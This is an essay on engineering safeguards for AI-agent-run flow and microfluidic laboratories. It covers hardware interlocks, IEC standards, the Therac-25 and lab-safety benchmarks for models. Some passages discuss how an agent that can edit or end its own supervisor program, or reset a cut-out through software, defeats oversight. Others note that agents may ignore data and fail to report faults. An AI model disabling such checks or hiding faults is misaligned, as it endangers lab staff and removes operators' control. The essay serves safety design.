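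*Safety Guidelines for Continuous Processing* (Johnson and Niemeier, 2020) gives advice for laboratory flow equipment, much of it about the parts around the reactor. It recommends pressure relief at the outlet of every pump that delivers a fixed volume, vessels to catch liquid if a collection bottle overfills, and protection against backflow into the feeds. It also warns against pumping non-conductive liquids quickly through plastic tubing, because static charge can build up and spark. Its automatic shut-offs respond to temperature, pressure and fill level. Fill level matters even when volumes are small, because a bottle can overfill in a lab of any scale.

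A small channel also does not limit how much product a lab can make over time. Kockmann and colleagues describe a flow process that made more than 300 kilograms of a boron compound, though presumably in equipment larger than a chip. At 1 microlitre per second, a chip could still process 3.6 litres in 1,000 hours, the upper limit that Damir and colleagues give for AlphaFlow's campaign. A much smaller amount of a very potent poison would be enough to cause harm.

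Long campaigns also run through nights and weekends without staff, when an accident in a small vessel can cause more damage than the vessel's size suggests. The University of Delaware's *Incident Involving Unattended Reaction* describes a fire after a tube apparently exploded in a fume hood during an ordinary manual experiment. Solvent stored in the hood fed the fire, and water from three sprinkler heads ran for about two and a half hours, adding to the damage. The researcher had reportedly run the reaction before with the same apparatus, although the reaction needed a high-pressure reactor.

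There are no known reports of an injury, fire or explosion in an automated flow laboratory. This is weak evidence of safety, because few such labs exist and researchers have little incentive to publish their near misses. Concern about self-driving labs is nevertheless growing. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) calls for safeguards against everything from near misses to catastrophic failures. *PREVENT* (2025), which deals with mobile robots that carry chemicals between instruments, notes that the robots' usual sensors can miss a spill, a dropped vial or a contaminated glove. A microfluidic lab involves less open handling of chemicals, unless a robot also refills its bottles.

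So Damir and colleagues' claim holds for the heat and material in the channel, and for exposure during normal running, but it is not a reason to leave out a leak sensor or a heater cut-out.

### From a hazard study to a blocked channel

Process engineers look for such problems with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team divides a diagram of the plant into sections and states what each should do. It then combines guide words such as "more", "less" and "none" with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature to identify possible deviations, such as "less flow", and works out each deviation's causes, its consequences and how to prevent it. Kockmann and colleagues report that Klais and colleagues extended the method to very small equipment, with added guide words for short reaction times, narrow channels and reactions that respond sharply to small changes. Kockmann and colleagues'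 own checklist includes blocked flow, power loss and operation without staff.

A HAZOP covers a known process, but an agent can write a new procedure the day after the study ends. The study's findings about the plumbing would still hold, but those that assume a particular order of steps might not.

"No flow" in a waste line is a good example because the result depends so much on the pump. The numbers here are illustrative. A syringe pump delivers 1 microlitre per second, and the pressure on the chip is steady at 1.5 bar above atmospheric. The tubing stretches slightly under pressure and stores 5 microlitres for every extra bar. The chip's layers separate at 2 bar. If a particle then blocks the outlet completely, the pump keeps pushing liquid into the tubing, and the pressure rises at a rate of

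dP/dt = Q/C = (1 µL/s) / (5 µL/bar) = 0.2 bar/s

where Q is the flow rate and C is the volume stored per bar. The chip has half a bar to spare, so it fails after 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 seconds. This is the process safety time, the time between a fault and the harm it causes if nothing intervenes. A safeguard has to detect the fault, decide and finish acting within it.

Agents are too slow for this. In *AEGIS*, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) timed a monitor that uses a camera and a vision-language model to watch a pipetting robot. The monitor took about 4 seconds to collect images and 5.5 seconds to get the model's output. The robot stopped even later, an average of 13.3 seconds after the fault, because it pauses only between certain steps. The table applies those timings to the blocked chip.

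| Time after the blockage | Event | Pressure if nothing has burst or opened |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | A relief valve set at 1.8 bar would open | 1.8 bar |
| 2.5 s | The chip fails | 2.0 bar |
| 5.5 s | The model would reply, if it had its data instantly | 2.6 bar |
| 9.5 s | The monitor would send its pause command | 3.4 bar |
| 13.3 s | The robot would stop | 4.2 bar |

In *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an agent ran flow chemistry experiments over five days on RoboChem-Flex, the modular platform for light-driven chemistry. It made 1,108 calls to language models, and the models and their tools ran for a total of 2 hours and 16 minutes. That gives another rough figure, an average of about seven seconds per call, which is nearly three times as long as the chip allows.

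A person watching the pressure reading with a hand on the stop button might just press it in time. Someone across the room probably would not, and at night there may be nobody there.

Stopping the pump after a blockage would not lower the pressure, because the stretched tubing would keep pushing on the liquid in the chip until something let it out. A script that checked the pressure every hundredth of a second could stop the pump in time, but only if the sensor were between the pump and the blockage, since the pressure would fall beyond the blockage.

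The process safety time depends heavily on the tubing's stiffness, the flow rate and any trapped air. Stiffer tubing that stored half a microlitre per bar would cut it to a quarter of a second. With the original tubing, a tenfold slower flow would extend it to 25 seconds, long enough for the monitor's pause command to arrive. A 25-microlitre air bubble upstream of the blockage would shrink by about 4 microlitres as the pressure rose from 1.5 to 2 bar, adding another four seconds, so removing a bubble may shorten the time. Anyone who relies on an agent to stop a pump therefore needs to measure these quantities on the actual rig.

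Channels can also clog slowly. A one-third increase in resistance raises the steady pressure from 1.5 to 2 bar. Since resistance depends on the fourth power of the radius, a deposit that narrows the whole channel by 7 per cent would cause that increase. If the deposit takes a day to build up, an alarm at 1.7 bar gives an agent or a person hours to respond.

If a pressure source that cannot exceed 1.8 bar replaces the syringe pump, a blocked outlet stops the flow and the pressure levels off below the 2 bar at which the chip fails. No one has to react quickly to save the chip, provided that software cannot raise the limit. According to Klais and colleagues, a microreactor is not at risk from overpressure as long as at least one end is open. With this pressure source, the chip survives even if its outlet is completely blocked.

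If the flow stops, the sample may be ruined. Liquid that should have spent a minute over the heater stays there indefinitely, and cells downstream get no fresh medium. If the control software doesn't detect the stoppage, it will also record a result for conditions that never occurred.

### How a fault becomes a data point

Solids are the best-known cause of trouble in small channels. Damir and colleagues cite a 2005 assessment by Lonza, a Swiss chemical manufacturer, which found that solids made more than 60 per cent of reactions otherwise suited to continuous processing impractical at microscale. The estimate is old and comes from one company's experience, so it cannot be taken as a failure rate for today's self-driving labs. But it explains why Damir and colleagues list clogging first among typical failures, ahead of pump drift and sensor fouling. Clogging is still a problem with perovskite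 nanocrystals. The changes in concentration or temperature that an optimiser makes can cause crystals to form too early, and salts then block the channel.

A remedy for clogging can introduce another hazard, such as high temperature. Kockmann and colleagues describe a synthesis in which temperatures of up to 210 °C kept the product molten and the channel clear.

A partial clog is often worse for the data than a complete one, because the experiment carries on. Suppose two pressure sources feed equal amounts of A and B into a reactor, and a deposit doubles the resistance of A's inlet. A's flow halves, so the mixture changes from 1:1 to 1:2. The total flow falls by a quarter, so the liquid spends a third longer in the reactor. Both pressure readings remain correct. The optimiser records the result as if the mixture had been 1:1 and the reaction time had been as planned. The deposit may then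 spoil the next experiment.

Bubbles distort both doses and measurements. The pump must compress a bubble before it can push liquid out, and the 4 microlitres that the earlier bubble absorbs would be a large part of an AlphaFlow dose. The missing liquid may come out later when the pressure drops and end up in a different experiment. A bubble in front of an optical sensor scatters light, which can look like a change in the product. Cameras may miss the bubbles. In recorded tests on the pipetting robot, Setty and colleagues' image model caught only one of six air bubbles, and some may have been too small for the camera to resolve.

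Pump drift is a gradual change in the volume a pump delivers for the same command. Johnson and Niemeier describe a simple check called "catch-and-weigh", in which someone collects the liquid for a measured time and weighs it. Without a check like this, the commanded volume is the only figure available to the software.

Sensors drift as well. Deposits cloud their windows, and Damir and colleagues add that fluorescence signals fade under repeated illumination and shift with temperature. If deposits dim a signal by 1 per cent a day, readings are 19 per cent too low after three weeks. Optimisers tend to test their most promising recipes late in a campaign, so the error would be largest in the best results.

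Some measurement errors do little harm to the search. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) simulated a self-driving microfluidics lab using published data and made every reading 20 per cent too high or too low. Loops that kept measuring and updating their models still reached the target in about three to five measurements, while a model that started out perfect but never updated needed six or seven. However, the simulation expressed the target in the same distorted units, so a lab that needs particles of a particular true size would reach the wrong size in just as few measurements. The simulation also kept the error constant, so it didn't test errors that change during a campaign, such as those caused by a thickening film.

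Möller and colleagues documented a case on another platform, RAISE, which is not described as microfluidic. It mixes liquids and photographs droplets to measure the angle at which they meet a surface. Their agent was looking for a mixture of ethanol and detergent with an angle of 65 degrees, and its program recorded every failed evaluation as 180 degrees, an extremely bad result. One early suggestion required more ethanol than the equipment could supply. After it received the penalty, the next eight suggestions all stayed below 20 per cent ethanol. Later, a light behind the droplet shifted slightly and the software could no longer find the droplet's outline. The program then also recorded 180 degrees for two feasible mixtures with 30 to 36 per cent ethanol, which were close to the best results so far.

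The experimentalist found the shifted light, but nobody told the agent during the campaign. When the agent reviewed the results, it recognised that a failed measurement should count as missing data, and with the operator's approval it started a clean campaign using the valid results. The false scores had been steering the search away from high ethanol concentrations, but the best angle, 67.8 degrees, came from a final experiment at about 50 per cent ethanol, the highest concentration the equipment could supply.

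An agent could also miss bad data because it pays too little attention to data in general. Möller and colleagues cite a study by Gupta and colleagues in which shuffling the measured results left agents' performance essentially unchanged, which suggests the agents chose experiments based on what they already knew. A fouled sensor would not mislead such an agent much, but the agent would be unlikely to report the fault.

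Repeating a reference experiment periodically would expose many of these faults, because a known recipe should keep giving the same result. Canty, Bennett and colleagues write in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that only a fraction of self-driving labs include repeated validation experiments to reduce systematic errors. They also warn that bad data can spread when laboratories share results. Clogs also show up as a change in flow or pressure, whichever the pump does not hold constant.

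Alarms based only on results catch fewer kinds of fault. In the RoboChem-Flex campaign, the first experiment gave a yield of exactly zero and still passed the automatic analysis. When the operator asked the agent to investigate, it examined the raw spectrum, found no peak where the product's should have been, and concluded that the reaction had really failed. The agent also ran a supervisor program that would halt the campaign after five zero-yield or no-peak results in a row. That program would catch a dead instrument, though only after five experiments, and it would never be triggered by a fault that halved every yield.

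## What makes a safeguard an interlock

An interlock must work no matter what the controller commands. It therefore needs a stated condition, a way to detect whether the condition holds, and a mechanism that can prevent or stop the action and that the controller cannot override. The supervisor program in the RoboChem-Flex campaign resembles an interlock, but the agent ran it, and an agent that can start a program can usually edit or end it too.

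Some interlocks prevent an action from starting. For example, a switch on the lid of a light-driven reactor can keep the lamp off while the lid is open. Others, called trips, stop an action already under way, as when a cut-out turns off an overheating heater. A few need no sensor, such as a multiplexer whose channel layout lets only one of its three inlets open at a time.

### Six mechanisms on one heated reactor

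A heated flow reactor is a useful example for distinguishing interlocks from the mechanisms people confuse with them. The numbers here are illustrative. Tubing that holds a millilitre of liquid runs through a 200-gram aluminium block with a 50-watt heater. A temperature controller reads a sensor in the block and switches the heater through a relay. Experiments run at up to 120 °C, and the reaction mixture starts to decompose at 160 °C.

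The set point is the temperature that the controller tries to reach, here 120 °C. A software limit in the driver rejects any request above 130 °C. An alarm alerts someone when the controller's sensor reads more than 130 °C, and that person decides how to respond. An emergency stop is a button that a person can press to cut the power. A permission lets the agent request up to 120 °C on its own, but the agent needs a chemist's approval to request more. The interlock is a separate cut-out in which a second sensor in the block opens a second relay at 140 °C. The agent's software has no connection to the second sensor or the second relay.

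The table shows what each would do, acting alone, in three situations.

| Mechanism | The agent requests 200 °C | The heater's relay sticks on | The control sensor slips out and reads 25 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set point | The controller aims for 200 °C | No effect | The controller keeps heating |
| Software limit | Rejects the request | No effect | No effect |
| Permission | Refuses, or asks a chemist | No effect | No effect |
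| Alarm | Sounds at 130 °C | Sounds at 130 °C | Stays silent |
| Emergency stop | Works if someone presses it | Works if someone presses it | Works if someone presses it |
| Interlock | Cuts the power at 140 °C | Cuts the power at 140 °C | Cuts the power at 140 °C |

The software limit and the permission both act on requests, so neither can help when the request was reasonable but the equipment failed. The limit is the same for everyone, while the permission depends on who is asking and who has approved the request.

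The emergency stop handles every fault in the table, but only if someone is in the room and notices. The Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* describes it as a "complementary protective measure", a backup rather than a primary way to reduce risk. An unattended lab has to rely on protective stops instead. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, part of the manual for an industrial robot controller, distinguishes these from emergency stops and describes them as coming from a device, such as a sensor that detects a person nearby.

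### What engineers require

Three international standards cover most of this subject. IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety systems that use electronics or software, IEC 61511 adapts it for chemical plants and similar industries, and IEC 61010 covers electrical equipment in laboratories. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511, which the Bureau of Indian Standards republished unchanged as *Functional safety* (2009), defines a protection layer as any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation. A relief valve qualifies, and an emergency plan can too. The definitions in IEC 61511 were written for process plants but also suit research laboratories well, and the standard allows for uses that protect only equipment.

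Under IEC 61511, independence means that neither a failure of the ordinary control functions nor programming access to them can cause a dangerous failure of the safety function. Programming access is especially relevant to agents that write code. If an agent can change the cut-out's threshold from the computer that runs the experiment, the cut-out is not independent, even if the agent has never done so.

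The cut-out also needs its own sensor and its own final element, the part that physically acts, such as a relay or valve. If it opened the same relay that the temperature controller uses, a stuck relay would both cause the overheating and prevent the cut-out from ending it. IEC 61511 allows a safety system to share a device like this only after an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. If safety depends on a person responding to an alarm, the alarm is also part of the safety system and must be independent of the controller, but the alarm in the table is not.

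An interlock must finish acting within the process safety time. A 50-watt heater that sticks on warms 200 grams of aluminium at a rate of

dT/dt = P/(mc) = 50 W / (200 g × 0.9 J/g·°C) ≈ 0.28 °C/s

where P is the heater's power, m the mass of the block and c the heat that one gram absorbs per degree. Ignoring heat losses, the block takes 144 seconds to go from 120 to 160 °C. The cut-out trips at 140 °C, after 72 seconds, and has another 72 seconds in which to open its relay and let the heat already in the heater spread out. An agent that needs seven seconds per call could respond in time too, unlike in the case of the blocked chip. But if the control sensor had slipped out, the agent would be reading 25 °C.

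After a trip, the equipment should stay off until someone deliberately resets it. Under IEC's *Safety requirements for electrical equipment for measurement, control, and laboratory use* (2001), a device that acts when a temperature control fails may reset itself only if the part it protects can no longer work. If the relay were stuck and the cut-out reset itself, the block would cool a little, heat back up to 140 °C and repeat this all night. An agent that could reset the cut-out through software might cause the same cycle, so the reset should be a physical button.

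Finally, someone has to test the interlock periodically, because a broken cut-out looks the same as one that has not been needed. If the cut-out fails unnoticed once in 50 years on average and someone tests it every year, a fault stays hidden for half a year on average. The chance that the cut-out is broken when it is needed is then 0.5/50, or 1 in 100. Monthly tests reduce this to 1 in 1,200. A useful test heats the second sensor past its threshold and checks that the heater loses power. The 2001 edition of IEC 61010 requires manufacturers to operate such devices repeatedly, including at least 10,000 cycles for interlock switches whose reliability is in doubt, but a design test cannot reveal a wire that comes loose later.

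IEC has since revised the 2001 edition, and Intertek's *IEC 61010 Series* lists interlocks and safety-related controls among the subjects of a further amendment. The 2001 interlock clause also covers only hazards to operators, so a lab could lose a chip or a sample without breaching it.

### How much protection an interlock gives

IEC 61511 grades safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. A SIL 1 function fails between once in 10 and once in 100 demands, meaning occasions when it needs to act. Each higher level is ten times more reliable, up to SIL 4. If the figure of 50 years is correct, the cut-out with yearly tests is at the better end of SIL 1. A laboratory that builds its own cut-out will rarely have the data to support such a figure.

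Engineers may claim much less for an ordinary control system. Unless the manufacturer has built it to the standard, they may not claim that it reduces a risk by a factor of 10 or more, or that its dangerous failures occur less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). If the temperature controller fails dangerously at exactly that rate and the cut-out fails once in 100 demands, the block overheats about once in 1,100 years.

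This calculation assumes that demands are rare. Suppose an agent regularly asks for too much heat, no software limit stops it, and the cut-out trips every week. If the cut-out breaks, the next bad request arrives within days, probably before the next test. The block then overheats about as often as the cut-out breaks, once in 50 years, and monthly tests barely help. IEC 61511 therefore recommends a different measure, dangerous failures per hour, for functions that act more than once a year. An agent should not be able to routinely use an interlock to find the edge of the safe range. Software limits should reject nearly all its bad requests first, and someone should investigate every trip.

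### The Therac-25

The best-documented case of software replacing interlocks is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The machine, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electrons, it used a weak beam that magnets spread out. For X-rays, it aimed a beam with about 100 times the current at a metal target, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the resulting radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could burn through the patient.

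On the Therac-20, an earlier model, independent circuits monitored the beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded against unsafe operation. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software. One person wrote the software over several years, reusing parts of an older program. A 1983 safety analysis apparently left out programming errors. It gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 1 in 100 billion, with no justification.

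The first overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia. The hospital's physicist later estimated the dose at 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a typical treatment. When the physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, the company's engineers said it could not.

Seven weeks later in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine shut down after five seconds and displayed "no dose". After an error, it could either "suspend", which required a complete reset, or "pause", which let the operator continue by pressing one key, up to five times. This was a pause, so the operator pressed the key, then pressed it again after each of the next three shutdowns. The patient received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. Pressing the key was standard procedure. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and an operator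 involved in one of the overdoses testified that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible.

AECL blamed a switch that sensed the turntable's position, although it could not reproduce the fault. It modified the switch and claimed that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". Leveson and Turner think a software error was the more likely cause. In September 1985, a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate sensor, independent of the computer, to verify the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator requested such an interlock in November. It had also asked that dose-rate malfunctions require a full reset. AECL did not fit the interlock then, and instead of requiring a full reset, it reduced the number of one-key restarts allowed from five to three. Four more overdoses followed, two in Yakima, Washington, and two in Tyler,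 Texas.

After the second Tyler accident, investigators found a software problem. Leveson and Turner explain that several tasks shared memory without proper coordination, which caused race conditions, errors that appear only when events happen in a particular order. *Example of Therac-25* describes how an operator typed "x" for X-rays and quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The X-ray equipment moved out of the beam, but the beam stayed at its X-ray strength. The software cross-checked the treatment data, but it passed the results between tasks through shared variables, so the checks depended on the same mechanism that could fail.

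The Therac-20 provides the strongest evidence for hardware interlocks. Its software had faults related to those in the Therac-25, but its interlocks prevented injuries, so nobody recognised the faults until after the Therac-25 accidents. An interlock that trips without leaving a record can hide dangerous faults in a controller for years, and the next laboratory to use that controller may not have the interlock.

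In 1987, AECL announced a hardware circuit that would detect an unsafe level of radiation and halt the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as protection against both hardware failures and software errors. The circuit's response did not depend on why the beam was too strong. This is also the main attraction of interlocks for agents, whose errors are hard to list in advance.

Better programming alone would not have been enough. Leveson and Turner note that coding errors like these are unusual, and that most computer-related accidents come from requirements that omit something or mishandle some state of the system. An interlock's requirements can have the same defect. A cut-out set at 140 °C does not protect against a new reagent that decomposes at 100 °C. The trend that led to the Therac-25 has not reversed either. Thirty years later, Leveson's retrospective *The Therac-25*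 observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### Two checks that fail together

Process engineers usually protect a process with several layers, such as the control system, alarms, interlocks, relief valves and emergency plans. If two layers each fail once in 100 demands and their failures are independent, both fail once in 100 × 100 = 10,000 demands.

Real failures often have a shared cause. The reactor's two temperature sensors might come from the same faulty batch, or a technician might calibrate both against the same inaccurate thermometer. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, describe the usual way to account for this, the beta-factor model. It splits each check's failure probability p into a part βp, which affects both checks at once, and a part (1 − β)p, which is independent. The probability that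 both fail is then about

βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108, or about one failure in 930 demands. If 10 per cent of failures share a cause, the pair fails at almost eleven times the rate that simple multiplication gives.

| Failures that share a cause | Both checks fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | Once in 10,000 demands |
| 5% | Once in 1,700 |
| 10% | Once in 930 |
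| 15% | Once in 640 |
| 20% | Once in 480 |

A third check of the same kind hardly helps. With β at 10 per cent, all three would fail together about once in 1,000 demands, because the shared cause disables all of them. Making the checks different from each other is much more effective.

Hauge and colleagues examined about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations and found more shared failures than engineers had assumed. For sensors of level, pressure, temperature and flow, they suggest a β of 15 per cent, up from 6 per cent in an earlier handbook. Across all equipment groups, their values range from 11 to 20 per cent. Nobody appears to have published figures for microfluidic equipment. β could easily be higher there, because laboratories often run everything from one power strip, one compressor and one computer.

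Clogging is an obvious shared cause of failure in small channels. IEC 61511 suggests asking whether the material that plugs a relief valve could also plug the sensors. On a chip, the same salt crystals could block both the narrow branch to a pressure sensor and the relief valve beside it, so the sensor would keep reporting the old pressure and the valve would not open. Limiting the pressure at the gas supply, upstream of the reagents, avoids this problem because no crystals form there.

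Copies of a controller are not independent either. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* warns that a hot standby, a second control computer that waits to take over, does not count as redundancy. Both computers would probably run the same program with the same mistake. Likewise, two limits in one driver file provide little more protection than one if the agent can edit the file.

### When stopping everything is unsafe

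When an interlock trips, it should bring the equipment to a safe state, one it can stay in without harm. For a heater, this is usually "off". The heater's relay should need current to stay closed, so that a broken wire or a power cut also turns the heater off. Liquids are harder to bring to a safe state. IEC 61511 notes that a process may have to pass through several intermediate states, and that some safe states last only while something keeps controlling the process.

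Stopping the syringe pump on the blocked chip, for instance, leaves pressure trapped in the stretched tubing. At 5 extra microlitres per bar, the tubing holds 9 extra microlitres if the pump stops at 1.8 bar. This liquid may spray out when someone loosens a fitting. If a valve opens first, the liquid flows into the next experiment. For comparison, AlphaFlow's largest dose was 10 microlitres. BSI's *Safety of machinery* lists stored energy, such as that in a compressed spring, among the causes of unexpected start-up, and stretched tubing stores energy in the same way.

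Venting the line releases the pressure but can send reagent backwards. If reagents A and B meet at a junction and a safeguard vents A's feed line while B's supply stays at 1 bar, B flows through the junction and up A's line towards the vent. If A's bottle is on that line, the two reagents may react in the bottle. Venting A's line and keeping B under pressure are each safe alone but hazardous together, and IEC 61511 requires designers to identify such pairs of states. The remedy here is to close both inlets before venting, or to fit a check valve in each feed.

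Cutting the power to a coolant pump can also make things worse. The reaction mixture from the earlier example releases 100,000 joules per litre, enough to warm a typical organic solvent by 50 to 70 degrees if no heat escapes. The millilitre of liquid in the small reactor would release 100 joules, which the aluminium block could absorb while warming by about half a degree. A 100-millilitre reactor that depends on a flow of coolant has nothing comparable to absorb the heat. If its pump stops along with everything else, the unreacted liquid inside could get hot enough to boil.

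Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises the three categories of machine stop in IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The categories concern moving parts but apply fairly well to a flow reactor.

| Category | On a machine | On a flow reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Removes power immediately | Heater, pumps and coolant all lose power at once |
| 1 | Brings the machine to a controlled stop, then removes power | The heater goes off, solvent and coolant flow until the reactor is cool, then the pumps lose power |
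| 2 | Brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on | The flow pauses while the heater and pressure supply stay on |

Schneider Electric advises basing the choice of stop category on a risk assessment. Category 0 suits a leak of flammable solvent near a hot surface, if the reaction is safe without coolant. Category 1 suits most overheating reactions. Category 2 is convenient when an agent needs time to think between steps, but wenglor's *Stop Category* states that it must not be used to shut a machine down in an emergency. A paused reactor with its heater on can still overheat, so a pause should not count as a safe state.

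A category 1 stop can fail because it relies on equipment that must keep working during the stop. If the agent's computer runs the cooling sequence, the sequence won't run if that computer has crashed. A small separate controller could run it instead. If the solvent pump might be blocked, the sequence also needs a sensor to confirm flow and a fallback if there is no flow.

### Equipment that changes every week

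Researchers can reasonably object that hard-wired limits are too rigid for their work. A chemical plant may run one process for years, whereas *A flexible and affordable self-driving laboratory for automated reaction optimization* (Pilon, Savino and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboChem-Flex's hardware as customisable and built in-house. An interlock designed for one setup may be useless in the next, or a nuisance that people tend to bypass.

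Interlocks that are hard to change can slow research considerably. An account from Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, describes a centralised interlock system in which even a small change required a test of the whole system. A change typically took several weeks, and sometimes more than a month. By then researchers often no longer needed it, but it stayed in the system permanently. The account contrasts this with the ESRF, an X-ray research facility in France, where separate devices handle separate interlocks and staff can add new ones quickly. Neither is a microfluidic lab, but the comparison suggests that much of the delay came from putting every interlock in one system rather than from using hardware.

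A modular lab could do the same by giving each module its own protection. The heated block would keep its cut-out when moved to another rig, and only that cut-out would need a test. This works for hazards inside one module, but it would not prevent B from flowing up A's line, because that depends on how the modules connect.

Much of the dangerous equipment also changes less often than the chip. The 2001 edition of IEC 61010 requires its stricter pressure test only when the pressure exceeds 50 kilopascals and the pressure multiplied by the volume exceeds 200 kilopascal-litres. A two-litre reagent bottle at 150 kilopascals meets both conditions, with a product of 300 kilopascal-litres, while a chip with 100 microlitres of liquid at 200 kilopascals has a product of only 0.02. The chip may be different every week, but the bottle and its gas supply can stay the same for years, and a fixed relief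 valve on them restricts almost no experiments.

Hard-wired limits can be adjustable, too. IEC requires that nobody can adjust an overpressure device without a tool, but a chemist with a tool can still lower its setting before working with a fragile chip. A cut-out could have a key switch with positions for 80, 110 and 140 °C. An agent cannot turn the key, so a person has to change the setting and might forget to.

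Rebuilding the apparatus can disable an interlock even if nobody touches the interlock itself. For example, IEC 61010 forbids a shut-off valve between an overpressure device and the part it protects, but someone rerouting tubing could easily add one. A lab that changes weekly should therefore test its interlocks after each rebuild, although a yearly test might be enough for a fixed installation. Testing a cut-out and a relief valve might take a few minutes.

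The objection is strongest for rules about the order of steps. A rule that a wash must follow reagent A may become wrong within days, and rewiring a circuit for every such change would be impractical. These rules belong in software, with the fixed limits on heat and pressure still in place in case the software is wrong.

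## Whether a learned model can be the safeguard

An agent that runs a flow reactor already reads its sensors, and it can adapt to a new reagent faster than anyone can rewire a cut-out. It would be convenient if the agent could keep the equipment safe as well. The argument against relying on it has four premises:

1. A model sometimes misjudges physical danger.
2. When a model checks its own work, the check can fail for the same reason as the work.
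3. Nobody can put a reliable upper limit on how often this happens.
4. Some harm occurs before the model can respond.

A model can't be the safeguard against a hazard that acts faster than it does. For slower hazards, the argument against using it depends on the other three premises, because engineers routinely accept imperfect components if they know roughly how often they fail.

### Misjudging physical danger

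The biotechnology company Genentech tried the Model Hardware Standard on a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader, none of them microfluidic. Its researchers asked Claude to find the best pipetting speeds for water and for a viscous protein solution. According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, Claude settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the protein solution, speeds the company's experts considered reasonable. Claude also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip or to detect liquid.

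Claude did worse with bubbles, which change the volume a pipette draws up, disrupt the level sensors and spoil the optical reading. When a bubble caused an error, Claude retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Anthropic writes that the researchers had to guide Claude to recognise that the failure was physical rather than a software bug. After they told it to move to a clean well and mix less, it did so for the rest of the run.

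*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* (elmerdata.ai) points out that retrying a failed operation is often the right response. A failed software command usually leaves everything as it was, but a failed physical action may already have changed the liquid. On a microfluidic rig, an agent might respond to a "low flow" error by retrying at twice the flow rate. If the cause were a blocked outlet, the pressure on the chip in the earlier example would then rise twice as fast. The bubbles in Genentech's pilot endangered nobody, so the pilot is better evidence of a gap in physical understanding than of a safety failure.

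*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether models recognise laboratory hazards. It contains 765 multiple-choice questions in line with US workplace safety rules and 404 laboratory scenarios in which a model must identify the hazards or predict the consequences of an unsafe action. GPT-4o answered up to 86.55 per cent of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. People with safety training, mostly students, averaged about 66 per cent on a sample of the questions, answering from memory.

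The models did worse without a list of answers to choose from, and none scored above 70 per cent on identifying hazards. In one example, a technician mixes chemicals that release toxic gas, with cardboard boxes stacked nearby. The model's answer mentions a chemical spill and a blocked exit but not the gas. The leading models were also weaker on physical hazards, electricity and the use of equipment, which matter especially for pumps and heaters. These results cover models from mid-2025 and earlier, and the latest models appear to have no public scores.

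*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 164 tasks, using images from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. Each model had to identify what was unsafe, explain the risk and plan what to do. In the two most dangerous categories, the right plan was to stop and alert someone or to refuse the task. People with relevant training judged the risk correctly in 94.5 per cent of these cases. The best model in the main comparison, Gemini 3 Pro, did so in 77.1 per cent and underestimated the danger in the rest. GPT-5.2 had the highest overall safety score, 53.7 out of 100, compared with 87.3 for people.

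Sun and colleagues also found that models focused on opaque, high-contrast objects and overlooked transparent glassware. This is a serious weakness in microfluidics, where the chip, the tubing and many of the liquids are clear.

More recent models still make practical mistakes. *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, from the software company Benchling, describes a test based on the changes that scientists made to get real protocols to work. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2 per cent and GPT 5.6 scored 47.1 per cent. The test measured whether models understand how experiments behave, not whether they work safely, but the two overlap. A common mistake was treating a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't.

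The first premise is therefore well supported, although none of these tests involved a microfluidic chip. A score on photographs of a workbench also cannot be converted into a failure rate for a pump.

### Checking its own work

One remedy is to have the model review its plan before anything moves. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, built at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The system turns a chemist's request into a protocol for Big Kahuna, a commercial liquid-handling robot. The model's written instructions include the robot's limits, such as its vial sizes and parameter ranges, but Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that this "does not guarantee compliance with the specified requirements".

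AutoLabs has two kinds of self-check. A guided check looks for one common type of error at a time, such as the wrong array of vials. An unguided check looks for any mistake and can revise the protocol up to five times. Panapitiya and colleagues compared 20 configurations on five experiments, running each ten times. The unguided checks reduced errors in chemical quantities by 37 per cent in the simplest configuration and by more than half in the others. However, they made the list of steps less accurate, mainly by splitting one addition of water into several.

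Self-checks can work, but part of the improvement came from using a better model as the checker. Many of the agents ran on GPT-4o, while the unguided checks used o3-mini, which can reason through a problem at length. Panapitiya and colleagues think this difference probably played a decisive role.

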